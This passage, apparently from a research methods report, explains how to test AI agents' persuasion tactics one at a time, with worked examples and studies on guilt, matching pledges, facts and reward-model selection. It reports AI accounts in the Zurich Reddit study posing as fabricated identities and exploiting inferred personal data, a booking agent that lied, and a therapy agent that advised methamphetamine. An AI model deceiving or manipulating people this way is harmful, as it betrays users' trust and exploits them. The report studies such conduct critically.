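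#### An instruction to avoid the tactic

An ablation compares the agent's usual behaviour with its behaviour when an added line forbids it from using guilt. This comes closest to the decision a developer faces, which is whether to ban the tactic. The agent may comply by switching to pity or asking more often. When Williams and colleagues filtered their booking agent's training data, it made a similar switch, from lying to discouragement.

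A developer who wants to know what a ban on guilt would do should allow the substitution and record it. Someone who wants to measure the effect of guilt alone should prevent it, for example by having a second model delete or neutralise reproachful sentences in each draft before it is sent, while leaving the facts and length nearly unchanged. In either case, the measured effect will be small if the agent rarely uses guilt. If guilt appears in 10% of conversations and changes giving by 10 points in those, removing it changes the average by only 1 point.

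### Several wordings for each tactic

A trial with one guilt message and one comparison message tests only those two messages. Its result may not hold for guilt in general, because the effect may depend on the rest of the text. Fong and Grimmer report that 97% of the survey experiments they reviewed had only one text per condition.

Suppose guilt raises giving by 2 points on average across all plausible wordings, but the effect of any one wording typically differs from that average by about 4 points. A trial with one wording could then easily find a rise of 6 points or a drop of 2, however many people take part. With 25 randomly chosen wordings, the typical error from the choice of wording falls to $4/\sqrt{25}$, or 0.8 points. The trial doesn't need 25 times as many people, since each wording can go to a small share of them. But the analysis has to treat the wordings as a sample of all plausible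 wordings, or it will understate the uncertainty.

Fong and Grimmer used this design in an experiment to test whether information about an earlier American commitment to Hong Kong would make Americans more willing to support protesters there. They wrote 100 versions of the statement about the commitment and combined them with other statements, such as ones about the protesters' bravery, which allowed more than 555,000 texts. Mentioning the commitment raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale among 1,983 people in 2019, and by 2.7 points among 2,072 people in a repeat of the experiment in 2020.

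Many of the commitment statements mentioned dates around 1990, so the dates may have moved people rather than the commitment. Because the wordings varied, Fong and Grimmer could label the dates afterwards and adjust for them, which left effects of 4.7 and 2.5 points. With a single wording, they would have had to run the experiment again.

Even this careful design at first partly bundled the commitment with text length, because every text with three statements in 2019 included it. In 2020, Fong and Grimmer randomised the number of statements separately. The smaller effect that year might reflect this correction, although chance alone could explain the drop.

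For a trained agent, the wordings should come from its transcripts where possible. Testing a random sample of its guilt messages shows how well guilt works as this agent uses it. 25 guilt messages written by a researcher might work much better or much worse.

### Checking what people received

In a delivery check, coders apply the codebook to a sample of the texts that participants in each group received, without knowing which group a text came from. This shows whether the assigned tactic changed and whether anything else did. The coders should also label the other tactics and count words, facts and requests for money. Suppose guilt appears in 70% of the conversations with the instruction and 10% of those without it, while the average number of facts falls from five to three. The instruction then increased the use of guilt but also reduced the number of facts.

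Coders who label messages for guilt will miss other differences between the two groups of messages. To look for those, researchers can adapt a procedure that Modarressi and colleagues designed to detect unforeseen differences between two groups of texts. They delete the sentences labelled as guilt and have a language model guess from the remaining text which group each message came from. If it guesses better than chance on held-out messages, something else has changed, and people can read those messages to find out what.

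The check is clearest for the agent's first message, before the participant has responded to the tactic. Later differences may result from the guilt appeal itself. If people argue back and the agent then sends more facts, those facts are part of the appeal's effect, and researchers shouldn't adjust for them.

Asking participants whether they felt guilty is also useful, but it measures their reaction rather than what the agent wrote. Fong and Grimmer define the label by the text alone, so a tactic counts as delivered even if nobody noticed it. Unless researchers check the text for the tactic, they can't tell whether appealing to guilt didn't persuade people or the agent didn't do it.

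#### The effect of the instruction and the effect of the tactic

When chance assigns instructions, the difference in giving between the groups estimates the effect of the instruction. The effect of guilt itself is a different quantity, since some agents ignore the instruction and others use guilt without it. Let $R$ be 1 for conversations with the instruction and 0 for the others. A standard conversion is

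$$\frac{E[Y \mid R{=}1] - E[Y \mid R{=}0]}{\Pr(Z{=}1 \mid R{=}1) - \Pr(Z{=}1 \mid R{=}0)}.$$

If the instruction raises giving by 3 points, and guilt appears in 70% of conversations with the instruction and 10% without it, the estimated effect of guilt is $3/0.6$, or 5 points. This is the average effect in conversations where the agent used guilt only because of the instruction. The estimate assumes that the instruction never stops the agent from using guilt it would otherwise have used, and that the instruction affects giving only through guilt.

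The second assumption fails if the instruction also removes facts, and the division then enlarges the error. If the missing facts lowered giving by 2 points, the estimate is too low by $2/0.6$, or 3.3 points. When the delivery check finds such a change, it is safer to report the effect of the instruction and describe everything it altered.

The agent may have left guilt out of some instructed conversations because those people agreed to donate at once. Discarding these conversations would then leave a group of more reluctant people and bring back the confounding that random assignment had removed.

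### Consent, deception and the Zurich experiment

Researchers who assign people to be manipulated are trying to mislead or pressure them. In 2025, an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich provoked a public dispute about when this is acceptable. They had secretly used AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

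According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, the symbols users award to comments that changed their view. The accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* describes how another AI searched people's posting histories to infer details such as their race, gender and political beliefs, so that the replies could exploit those details.

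*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports how the researchers defended the study. They said that users of the forum ask for arguments against their views, that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but thought the subject important enough to justify it. The university at first agreed that the insights were important and the risks minimal, though it had formally warned the principal investigator.

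Critics rejected both the method and the claim of low risk. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that it had harmed the forum, which depends on users trusting that they are talking to people. The moderators objected that nobody had asked them and pointed out that they help researchers who ask.

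Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* also criticises the approval process. It contends that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised replies without seeking approval for the change. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations. The researchers eventually decided not to publish, and the university told Research Live that the committee would adopt stricter reviews and coordinate with online communities.

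The defence is weakest on consent. People who post an opinion ask for arguments, but they haven't agreed to be persuaded by a fabricated rape survivor. Reading each comment can catch dangerous advice, but it can't remove a deception that the researchers designed. Disclosure might have ruined this particular study, but Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulative prompts on recruited participants without deceiving a forum. Recruiting people makes a study less realistic, because they may be more suspicious and care less about the topic. But the Zurich design wouldn't have isolated a tactic anyway. It combined invented identities, personal details and arguments, so nobody could tell from the 137 deltas alone which of them worked.

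#### What participants should know

Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, told Horizons that participants have to be "informed about potential risks, even if those risks are low". Researchers testing tactics can disclose most of what matters without spoiling the result. They can tell participants that they will talk with an AI, that it may try to change their minds by unfair means, that some of what it writes may be false, and that they can stop at any time and still be paid. Researchers don't have to reveal which tactic each person will get. The warning may make participants more guarded, but equally so in both groups.

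Researchers can often avoid deceiving participants by making a message's claims true. If it promises that another donor will double the gift, they can provide the matching money, and if it gives a deadline, they can set a real one. When a message promotes a product, an invented product is safer than a real supplement that participants might go out and buy. An invented charity is more awkward, because taking people's money for it would be fraud unless they get the money back. Researchers can avoid this by paying participants a bonus and letting them donate from it to a real charity. However, people may give away a bonus more easily than their own money, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary donations.

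After the experiment, researchers should tell participants which tactic they received and correct each false statement individually, because a general remark that some claims were untrue leaves people to guess which. Researchers should also let participants take back a donation and withdraw their data. A correction doesn't always undo a belief, so it is safer to choose topics on which a lingering false belief would do little harm.

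#### Tactics to keep away from people

Some tactics shouldn't be tested on people even with consent and debriefing. Williams and colleagues' therapy agent advised taking methamphetamine, and no trial should send that advice to someone with a drug problem. Trials also shouldn't give false medical advice that people might act on before the debriefing, try to make someone doubt their own memory or sanity, or select lonely or dependent people because they are easier to influence. A live agent could do any of these things unprompted, so a trial that uses one needs a filter on its messages and someone who can stop a conversation.

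Researchers can study milder versions of some of these tactics. For example, an agent that plays down the drawbacks of an imaginary phone plan may show whether omission works without putting anyone's health at risk. Researchers can also show people a transcript and ask them to predict how someone else would react to it, though such predictions are weak evidence of what anyone would do. If training produces advice to take methamphetamine, a developer needs neither kind of study to justify training it out.

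## Factorial designs for several tactics at once

An agent often uses several tactics in one conversation, and a tactic that works alone may do little beside another. Once researchers have messages that add or remove a single tactic, they must therefore decide which combinations people will read. The invented fundraising agent has three tactics: guilt (G), the matching pledge (M) and facts about impact (F). Each can be present or absent, so there are $2^3 = 8$ versions of its request. Suppose the following percentages of people donate after each version, in a trial so large that chance hardly matters:

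| | Neither pledge nor facts | Facts only | Pledge only | Pledge and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guilt | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| With guilt | 34 | 44 | 36 | 46 |

### Adding or removing one tactic

The simplest trial has one group of people for each tactic and one group that reads the plain request. After reading the plain request, 40% of people donate. Guilt lowers that by 6 points, while the pledge and the facts each raise it by 10. A charity can learn from this the effect of adding one tactic to a plain request. But if its agent already uses guilt, adding the pledge would raise giving only from 34% to 36%. The charity couldn't learn this from the trial, because nobody in it read two tactics together.

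Researchers can also start from the complete request and remove one tactic at a time, as in an ablation. The complete request persuades 46% of people. Removing guilt raises this to 60%, removing the pledge lowers it to 44%, and removing the facts lowers it to 36%. The pledge now looks as if it adds very little, and guilt looks more than twice as harmful as it did in the other trial. Both results are accurate for the situation each trial tested.

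In a full factorial design, researchers randomly assign people across all eight versions. They can then estimate each tactic's average effect and whether that effect depends on the other tactics.

### Main effects and interactions

Let $\bar{Y}(g,m,f)$ be the percentage who would donate if everyone read the version with those settings, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The plain request is then $\bar{Y}(0,0,0) = 40$. The main effect of the pledge is the average of the differences it makes in the four possible settings of guilt and facts:

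$$\text{ME}_M = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g,f}\big[\bar{Y}(g,1,f) - \bar{Y}(g,0,f)\big] = \frac{10+10+2+2}{4} = 6.$$

The same calculation gives $(-6-6-14-14)/4 = -10$ for guilt. For the facts it gives 10, because they add 10 points in every setting.

An interaction is the amount by which one tactic's effect changes when another is present. For guilt and the pledge, averaged over the two settings of the facts, it is

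$$I_{GM} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{f}\Big\{\big[\bar{Y}(1,1,f) - \bar{Y}(1,0,f)\big] - \big[\bar{Y}(0,1,f) - \bar{Y}(0,0,f)\big]\Big\} = 2 - 10 = -8.$$

Comparing the effects of guilt gives the same result, since guilt lowers the outcome by 6 points without the pledge and by 14 with it, a difference of −8. Many statisticians report half of this figure. The general formula in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018), for instance, would give −4. Readers comparing two trials need to know which convention each one uses.

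A factorial trial can be much smaller than a set of separate trials because every participant counts towards every main effect. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, a plan for testing five parts of a health programme, gives a required sample size of 512 people, compared with 2,560 for five separate experiments.

This efficiency can lead researchers to report main effects and ignore interactions. In the example, the pledge adds either 10 points or 2, depending on the version, so its main effect of 6 points doesn't match its effect in any version that people read. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals and found that 19 had left interactions out of the analysis. When they put the interactions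 back, more than half of those results lost statistical significance. Some of the loss may reflect lower precision, because estimating what a tactic does on its own uses fewer participants than estimating its main effect. But even a precise main effect doesn't measure what a tactic does on its own.

### Running only some of the versions

The number of versions doubles with each tactic. With eight tactics there are 256, and writing and checking them all may be impractical. In a fractional factorial design, researchers run a chosen subset instead. Suppose they run only these four versions of the fundraising request:

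| Guilt | Pledge | Facts | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 46% |

The design looks fair, because each tactic is present in two versions and absent from two. Yet the estimated effect of the facts is

$$\frac{50+46}{2} - \frac{50+34}{2} = 6,$$

although the facts add 10 points in every setting of the full design.

In these four versions, the facts are present exactly when guilt and the pledge are both present or both absent. Comparing versions with and without facts is therefore the same as comparing versions where guilt and the pledge match with versions where they differ, and that second comparison measures their interaction. The estimate adds the two together:

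$$\text{ME}_F + \tfrac{1}{2}I_{GM} = 10 - 4 = 6.$$

Statisticians call this aliasing. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) works through the same half of a three-factor design and explains that researchers cannot tell whether they have estimated the main effect, the interaction or some combination of the two.

The four versions give the right main effects for guilt (−10) and the pledge (+6) only because two interactions happen to be zero. The estimate for guilt is mixed with the interaction between the pledge and the facts, and the estimate for the pledge is mixed with the interaction between guilt and the facts. The researchers couldn't tell from these four percentages alone that both interactions are zero. If they later ran the other four versions, they would get an estimate of 14 for the facts, and averaging it with the estimate of 6 from the first four would give the correct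 10.

A larger fractional design can separate each tactic's main effect from interactions between pairs of tactics. With flattery as a fourth tactic, researchers could do this by running the eight of the sixteen possible versions that contain an even number of tactics. The pairwise interactions would still be mixed with each other, so an apparent interaction between guilt and the pledge could really be one between facts and flattery.

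The designs answer different questions about the same invented donors:

| Design | Question | G | M | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group per tactic, plus the plain request | What does the tactic add to a plain request? | −6 | +10 | +10 |
| Complete request, with one tactic removed at a time | What does the tactic contribute to the complete request? | −14 | +2 | +10 |
| All eight versions | What does it do on average, and does that depend on the other tactics? | −10 | +6 | +10 |
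| The four versions above | What does it do on average, if tactics do not interact? | −10 | +6 | +6 |

A fractional factorial design makes sense for a first look at many tactics when interactions between them are probably small. That assumption is hard to justify for a trained policy. If the agent learned to combine two tactics, it may have done so because using them together earned more reward than using them separately.

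### Weighting by what the policy does

The main effect of 6 points for the pledge also depends on a choice that researchers can easily overlook. Half of the participants in the full design read an appeal to guilt, so the average gives equal weight to the pledge's effect with guilt and without it. If the policy uses guilt in 80% of its conversations, the pledge is worth

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.6$$

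points in that policy. In general, the weighted effect is

$$\sum_{g,f}\Pr(g,f)\big[\bar{Y}(g,1,f) - \bar{Y}(g,0,f)\big],$$

where $\Pr(g,f)$ is the share of the policy's conversations with that combination of guilt and facts. Social scientists call this an average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as an average over the joint distribution of all the other features. It comes from conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented profiles, such as those of political candidates, with randomly chosen features.

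The weights can change a study's conclusion. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals and found that 88% had given every value of each feature the same chance of appearing. They then reanalysed one of these studies, on whether voters discriminate against women. With equal weights, which produced many unrealistic candidates, being a woman made almost no difference to a congressional candidate's support (−0.09 percentage points). When they weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, women were at a disadvantage as Republicans and at an advantage as Democrats.

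Researchers studying an agent can take the weights from labelled transcripts. They can then either use guilt on 80% of participants or assign it evenly and reweight the results. Reweighting is usually less precise, but the same data can be reused for other agents. For a successor that used guilt in only 10% of conversations, the pledge's effect would be 9.2 points, provided that people responded to the two tactics as before.

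Knowing how often the agent uses each tactic may not be enough, because it also matters which tactics it combines. If the agent offers the pledge only in conversations where it also uses guilt, the pledge adds 2 points wherever it occurs, even if guilt is rare overall. The calculation also assumes that guilt works equally well on the people the agent would have chosen to use it on.

### Combinations that cannot exist

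Some combinations of tactics make no sense. The deadline "The other donor's offer ends tonight" requires an offer, so researchers can't test it without the pledge. Suppose 40% of people donate after a plain request, 50% after the pledge alone and 44% after the pledge with the deadline. If equally many people see each version, the two pledge versions average 47%, so pooling them makes the pledge seem to add 7 points. The pledge alone adds 10, and the deadline then takes away 6. The analysis should compare the plain request with the pledge alone, then the pledge alone with the pledge plus the deadline, and leave the effect of a deadline without a pledge undefined.

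Dropping the absurd versions doesn't make the rest representative. De la Cuesta and colleagues point out that researchers often remove impossible profiles, such as doctors without a college degree, but the remaining profiles may still appear far more or less often in the experiment than in real life. The same problem arises with combinations of tactics that an agent could use but rarely does.

Tactics that exclude each other fit better as settings of a single factor. For example, an agent whose booking has failed can admit it, lie about it, discourage the user or carry on regardless, which makes one factor with four settings. One setting should use none of the tactics being tested. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) describes an experiment that crossed a personified or non-personified chatbot with emotional or logical persuasion. This design can show which kind of persuasion raises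 more money, but without a version that uses neither kind, it can't show whether either works better than simply asking.

### How many effects to test

A full factorial design with $k$ tactics has $2^k - 1$ effects (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012, *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*). With three tactics, there are seven: three main effects, three interactions between pairs of tactics and one interaction among all three. With eight tactics, there are 255. Testing even seven effects, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time if no effect were real.

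The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the seven p-values would have to be below about 0.007. This also makes real effects harder to detect. Researchers can reduce this problem by naming, before the trial, the main effects and the few interactions they care about, and treating everything else as exploratory.

How strict the threshold should be depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of therapy components that used a looser threshold of 10%, because its planners did not want to discard a component that might help. A developer who screens an agent for harmful tactics might reasonably do the same and accept some false alarms, but someone who plans to announce that guilt raises donations should use a stricter threshold.

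### A charity chatbot that asks questions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, ran a factorial trial based on part of the PersuasionForGood codebook, in which Wang and colleagues had separated persuaders' questions from their appeals. Shi and colleagues' chatbot opened with two personal questions (such as "Do you have kids?"), two non-personal ones (such as "Have you heard of Save the Children?"), all four or none. It was named either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". They describe this as a design with two names and four kinds of opening. Because the four openings are all the combinations of two tactics, the design has the same eight-version structure as the fundraising example.

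The 790 participants, about 100 per version, each received $2 and could give any part of it to the charity. The chatbot asked its questions, then made its appeals in a fixed order, starting with credibility and ending with personal stories. Its wording came from the earlier conversations between people. This older rule-based program is much less fluent than current language models, but it let the researchers tightly control when each tactic appeared.

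Overall, 45% of participants donated. Those who got no questions donated slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. The questions may still have helped, because with about 395 people on each side of the comparison, the estimate of a main effect is uncertain by roughly 7 percentage points in either direction. For an interaction, the uncertainty is roughly 14 points, so the study could easily have missed one of −8 points, like the one between guilt and the pledge.

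The headline findings concern what participants believed about the chatbot, which the study did not assign at random. People who thought they were talking to a human had about 1.6 times the odds of donating, and personal questions seemed to work better on them. The label hardly affected these beliefs, since 36.1% of people who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought it was human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". Trusting people may both take a chatbot for a person and give more money. The questions may also have shaped the belief, as one participant thought the partner was human because it had asked about parenthood. If so, grouping people by belief means comparing different kinds of people in each version, and the comparison is no longer randomized.

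Shi and colleagues also looked only at participants who believed the label, and found that "Jessie (bot)" lowered donations. The same objection applies, because this compares the third of one group who took the chatbot for a human with the nearly two-thirds of the other who took it for a bot. In this smaller set, the bot label significantly reduced giving among people who got only personal questions, but the interaction between label and questions was not significant. A significant effect in one version and a nonsignificant one in another are not enough to establish an interaction. Researchers have to test the difference between the two effects, which $I$ measures.

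### Fourteen kinds of political argument

In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022) gave up measuring interactions between tactics so that they could test many more wordings. They compared 14 rhetorical elements, including appeals to expertise, metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives. For each element, they prepared one argument for and one against each of 12 British policies, making $14 \times 12 \times 2 = 336$ arguments. Where they could, they adapted speeches from parliamentary debates.

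They showed 3,317 people pairs of arguments about the same policy and asked which was more persuasive, with "about the same" as a third option. Each person judged pairs on four policies, for 13,268 comparisons in all. The analysis gave each argument $j$ a strength made up of three parts:

$$\alpha_j = \delta_{p(j),s(j)} + \mu_{e(j)} + \nu_j.$$

Here $\delta$ is how convincing people find that side of that policy, $\mu$ is the average strength of the element, and $\nu$ is how far the argument departs from that average. An argument won more often the further its strength exceeded its rival's. Each argument appeared in only about 79 comparisons, too few to judge it well by itself, but Blumenau and Lauderdale could estimate each element's average strength and the spread around those averages by combining all the comparisons.

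Appeals to expertise had the highest average, though the probability that they were the strongest of the 14 elements was only 0.53. Metaphors and attacks on motives had the lowest averages. Arguments that used the same element differed from each other much more than the averages did. Comparisons with other countries, for example, were among the strongest arguments for nationalising the railways and among the weakest for closing large shops on Boxing Day. Longer arguments did somewhat better, but adjusting for length and six other features barely changed the ranking.

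These averages weight all 12 policies equally, so they have the same weakness as an equally weighted main effect. An agent that argues only about railways would benefit from using a country comparison, whatever that tactic's average effect. This also casts doubt on the many experiments that test a kind of rhetoric on a single issue.

People may rate an argument as persuasive without being persuaded by it, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment with 6,600 new people. Each person read a paragraph for a policy and a paragraph against it, one built from the strongest arguments on its side and the other from the weakest. Support for a sugar tax was 19 points higher when the strong paragraph argued for it. Across the 12 policies, larger gaps in the first experiment's ratings predicted larger differences in support, which is good evidence that the ratings reflected how persuasive the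 arguments actually were.

The second experiment combined arguments but did not vary the combinations systematically. To predict its results, Blumenau and Lauderdale averaged the strengths of the arguments in each paragraph, though they acknowledge that the strongest one may account for most of a paragraph's effect. They also suggest that attacks on opponents might work better alongside populist appeals. To test this, researchers would need arguments with both elements, with each one alone, and with neither.

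## What experiments on separate tactics have found

Experiments with conversational AI have fairly consistently found that an agent changes fewer minds when it can't use facts. Researchers know much less about guilt, flattery and other tactics a trained agent might pick up, because they have usually randomized whole sets of instructions instead of single tactics. The best evidence on emotional tactics comes from companion apps, and it concerns how long people keep chatting rather than what they come to believe.

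### Taking away the facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examines why conversations with a chatbot weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they believed, and a language model condensed the description into one sentence. The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), then rated it again after three rounds of chat. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and the second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

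In the first experiment, chance decided which version of the conversation each participant had. The standard chatbot had instructions to talk the person out of the theory by whatever arguments it liked. Five other versions each changed one feature of the instructions or of what participants knew:

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| No facts | The chatbot could not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
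| Just the facts | The chatbot had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The chatbot had to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected to debate the chatbot | 11.9 |
| Open aim | Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them | 9.1 |

After adjusting for people's initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that the ban on facts reduced the chatbot's effect on belief by 7.2 points, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 11.4. None of the other versions differed detectably from the standard one, including two that changed only how the researchers measured belief.

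These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the chatbot's total effect. Revealing the chatbot's aim, for example, could have reduced its effect by 6 points or increased it by 2. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that a friendly setting or a neutral appearance is essential, but either could contribute a few points. A developer would want to know about a tactic that adds 3 points to an agent's effect, but a trial of this size would usually miss it.

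In the second experiment, some participants read a single message that answered the reasons they had given for their belief. It lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated subject. The single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 100%. This is encouraging for trials of separate tactics, because researchers can control one message much more tightly than a live chat.

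### What the chatbot wrote instead

The ban on facts also changed the rest of what the chatbot wrote. It could no longer use counterevidence, critical thinking or alternative explanations, but it still had to write three persuasive messages and clearly present the theory as false, so it used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings. In 91% of its first messages, it asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks.

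Costello and colleagues measured this shift with a list of 16 tactics. They had compiled the list for an earlier study by repeatedly asking GPT-4 Turbo how it would dissuade someone from a conspiracy belief and keeping the answers that recurred, rather than by drawing tactics from transcripts. GPT-4o then rated how strongly the chatbot's first message used each tactic. Because many of the tactics overlap, the researchers used principal component analysis, which groups ratings that tend to rise and fall together, to reduce the list to five components.

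| Component | Examples of its tactics | Change when facts were banned | Extra fall in belief that went with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | Contrary evidence, other explanations | −1.90 | 4.9 |
| Sources and experts | Credible sources, expert consensus | −0.77 | 3.2 |
| Rapport | Common ground, patience | −0.03 | −0.1 |
| Stories | Anecdotes, metaphors | +1.83 | −1.1 |
| Harms and empathy | The theory's effect on other people | +0.58 | −0.8 |

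The third column is in standard deviations, which measure how much scores typically vary between conversations. The last column gives the points of belief associated with one more standard deviation of a component when the other four stay the same. Its last three figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The 7.2-point loss therefore combines two changes. If $E$ is what the evidence contributed and $S$ is what the added stories and empathy contributed, then

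$$E - S = 7.2.$$

If the stories lowered belief by 2 points, the evidence lowered it by 9.2, but if the stories irritated people and raised belief by 3 points, the evidence lowered it by only 4.2. A factorial trial with and without each could separate their effects. Even then, "evidence" would be a mixture, because the ban removed specific facts, citations and precision together, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge.

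#### Why the components are weaker evidence

The last column of the table does not necessarily show the effect of each tactic, because only the chatbot's instructions were assigned at random, not how much evidence it used while following them. The chatbot read the participant's reasons before it wrote its first message, so those reasons could affect how much evidence it used. If someone believes that the Moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave, the chatbot can explain that a rod held the flag out, whereas someone with a general distrust of billionaires gives it fewer specific claims to rebut. If people with precise reasons are also easier to persuade, evidence will look more effective than it is.

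The researchers analysed only the first message, so resistance during the chat could not have influenced the chatbot's tactics. This avoids one problem with the observational findings about guilt in charity conversations.

The component analysis also doesn't fit the randomized result very well. In that analysis, the drop in facts and evidence accounts for 11.1 points of lost persuasion, or 69% of the total for all five components. That total is therefore about 16 points, but banning facts reduced the chatbot's persuasion by only about 7. Either some unmeasured feature of those conversations offset the other 9 points, or the figures in the last column are too large. The second explanation seems more likely, since nobody randomized the components.

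Instructing the chatbot to stick to the facts reduced rapport by 1.42 standard deviations, but its use of evidence barely changed and it remained about as persuasive. This randomized comparison suggests, independently of the component analysis, that persuasion depended little on rapport, although the estimate is uncertain enough that a loss of up to 3.7 points is plausible. Participants who changed their minds also mostly credited facts and logic. However, people are not always right about what persuaded them, and asking about the chatbot's comments may have led them to focus on content.

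### Facts in political arguments

Facts seem to matter in politics too. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates. Costello and colleagues report that, in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, these chatbots became much less persuasive when they could not make factual claims. The comparison probably has the same weakness as the one on conspiracy theories, because a chatbot that cannot use facts has to say something else instead.

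The normal effect of such chatbots limits how much persuasiveness they could lose without facts. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that, in the American part of the research, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is much less than the fall in belief in conspiracy theories, perhaps because people are more loyal to candidates or because their votes depend on fewer factual errors.

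In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether encouraging an agent to use facts makes it more persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

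Chance also decided which of eight instructions the model received. Most of these came from theories of political persuasion, not from transcripts of what the models did:

- give many facts and much evidence
- tell stories
- show that other people agree
- appeal to the person's moral values
- draw out the person's views before arguing, which is known as deep canvassing
- use rhetorical devices from British parliamentary debates
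- choose freely among all of these
- simply be as persuasive as possible

The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did significantly worse than the basic instruction, although people who study political campaigns think well of both.

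These are effects of instructions, not of single tactics. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so clearer reasoning or greater confidence that came with the claims may explain part of this association.

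The ranking may also depend on the model. A later comparison of leading commercial models found that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT substantially less persuasive. A tactic tested with one model may therefore work better or worse when another model uses it.

The studies that favour facts are also less independent than their number suggests. Costello, Pennycook and Rand all worked on the election study, and Lin and Rand worked on the British one. The studies used different subjects, countries and models, which makes their agreement more impressive. Still, a separate team might define "facts" differently or choose instructions that give storytelling a better chance.

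### Agents optimized to persuade

The British experiments include agents that the researchers had optimized to persuade, while most other experiments on tactics use an ordinary model with special instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two optimization methods, using conversations from their first experiment.

One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. After training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the models were only 0.3 points more persuasive, a difference that chance could easily explain.

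The other method used a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will move the person. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations with people. At each turn $s$ of a new conversation, the agent drafted $k$ possible replies, with $k$ equal to at least 12, and the reward model $\hat r$ chose the one with the highest predicted effect:

$$m^* = \underset{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_k\}}{\arg\max}\ \hat r(s, m).$$

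Using a reward model to choose among drafts made two open models from Meta 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose between.

This agent differs in two ways from a policy trained on simulated users. Its reward came from changes in real people's opinions, so it could not exploit a simulator's quirks. The method also only selected among the agent's drafts, without changing its parameters, so the agent could favour some kinds of reply but could not learn to write kinds it would never have drafted.

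The selected replies contained more checkable claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues regard the number of claims as a key driver of persuasion. It accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their randomized conditions, but for much less of the reward model's gain with the open models. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, and at 0.3 points per claim, that amounts to about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The 0.3 may not apply exactly to these models, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for the number of claims to explain most of the gain.

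The reward model must therefore have selected replies largely for some other quality, possibly better evidence, a warmer tone or more pressure. Researchers could find out which by comparing the selected replies with the rejected ones. Each set of drafts answers the same message under the same instruction, so this comparison would avoid the usual problem of two versions of an agent drifting into different conversations. The differences would be good candidates for a codebook and then for a trial.

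#### Persuasive claims that are less often true

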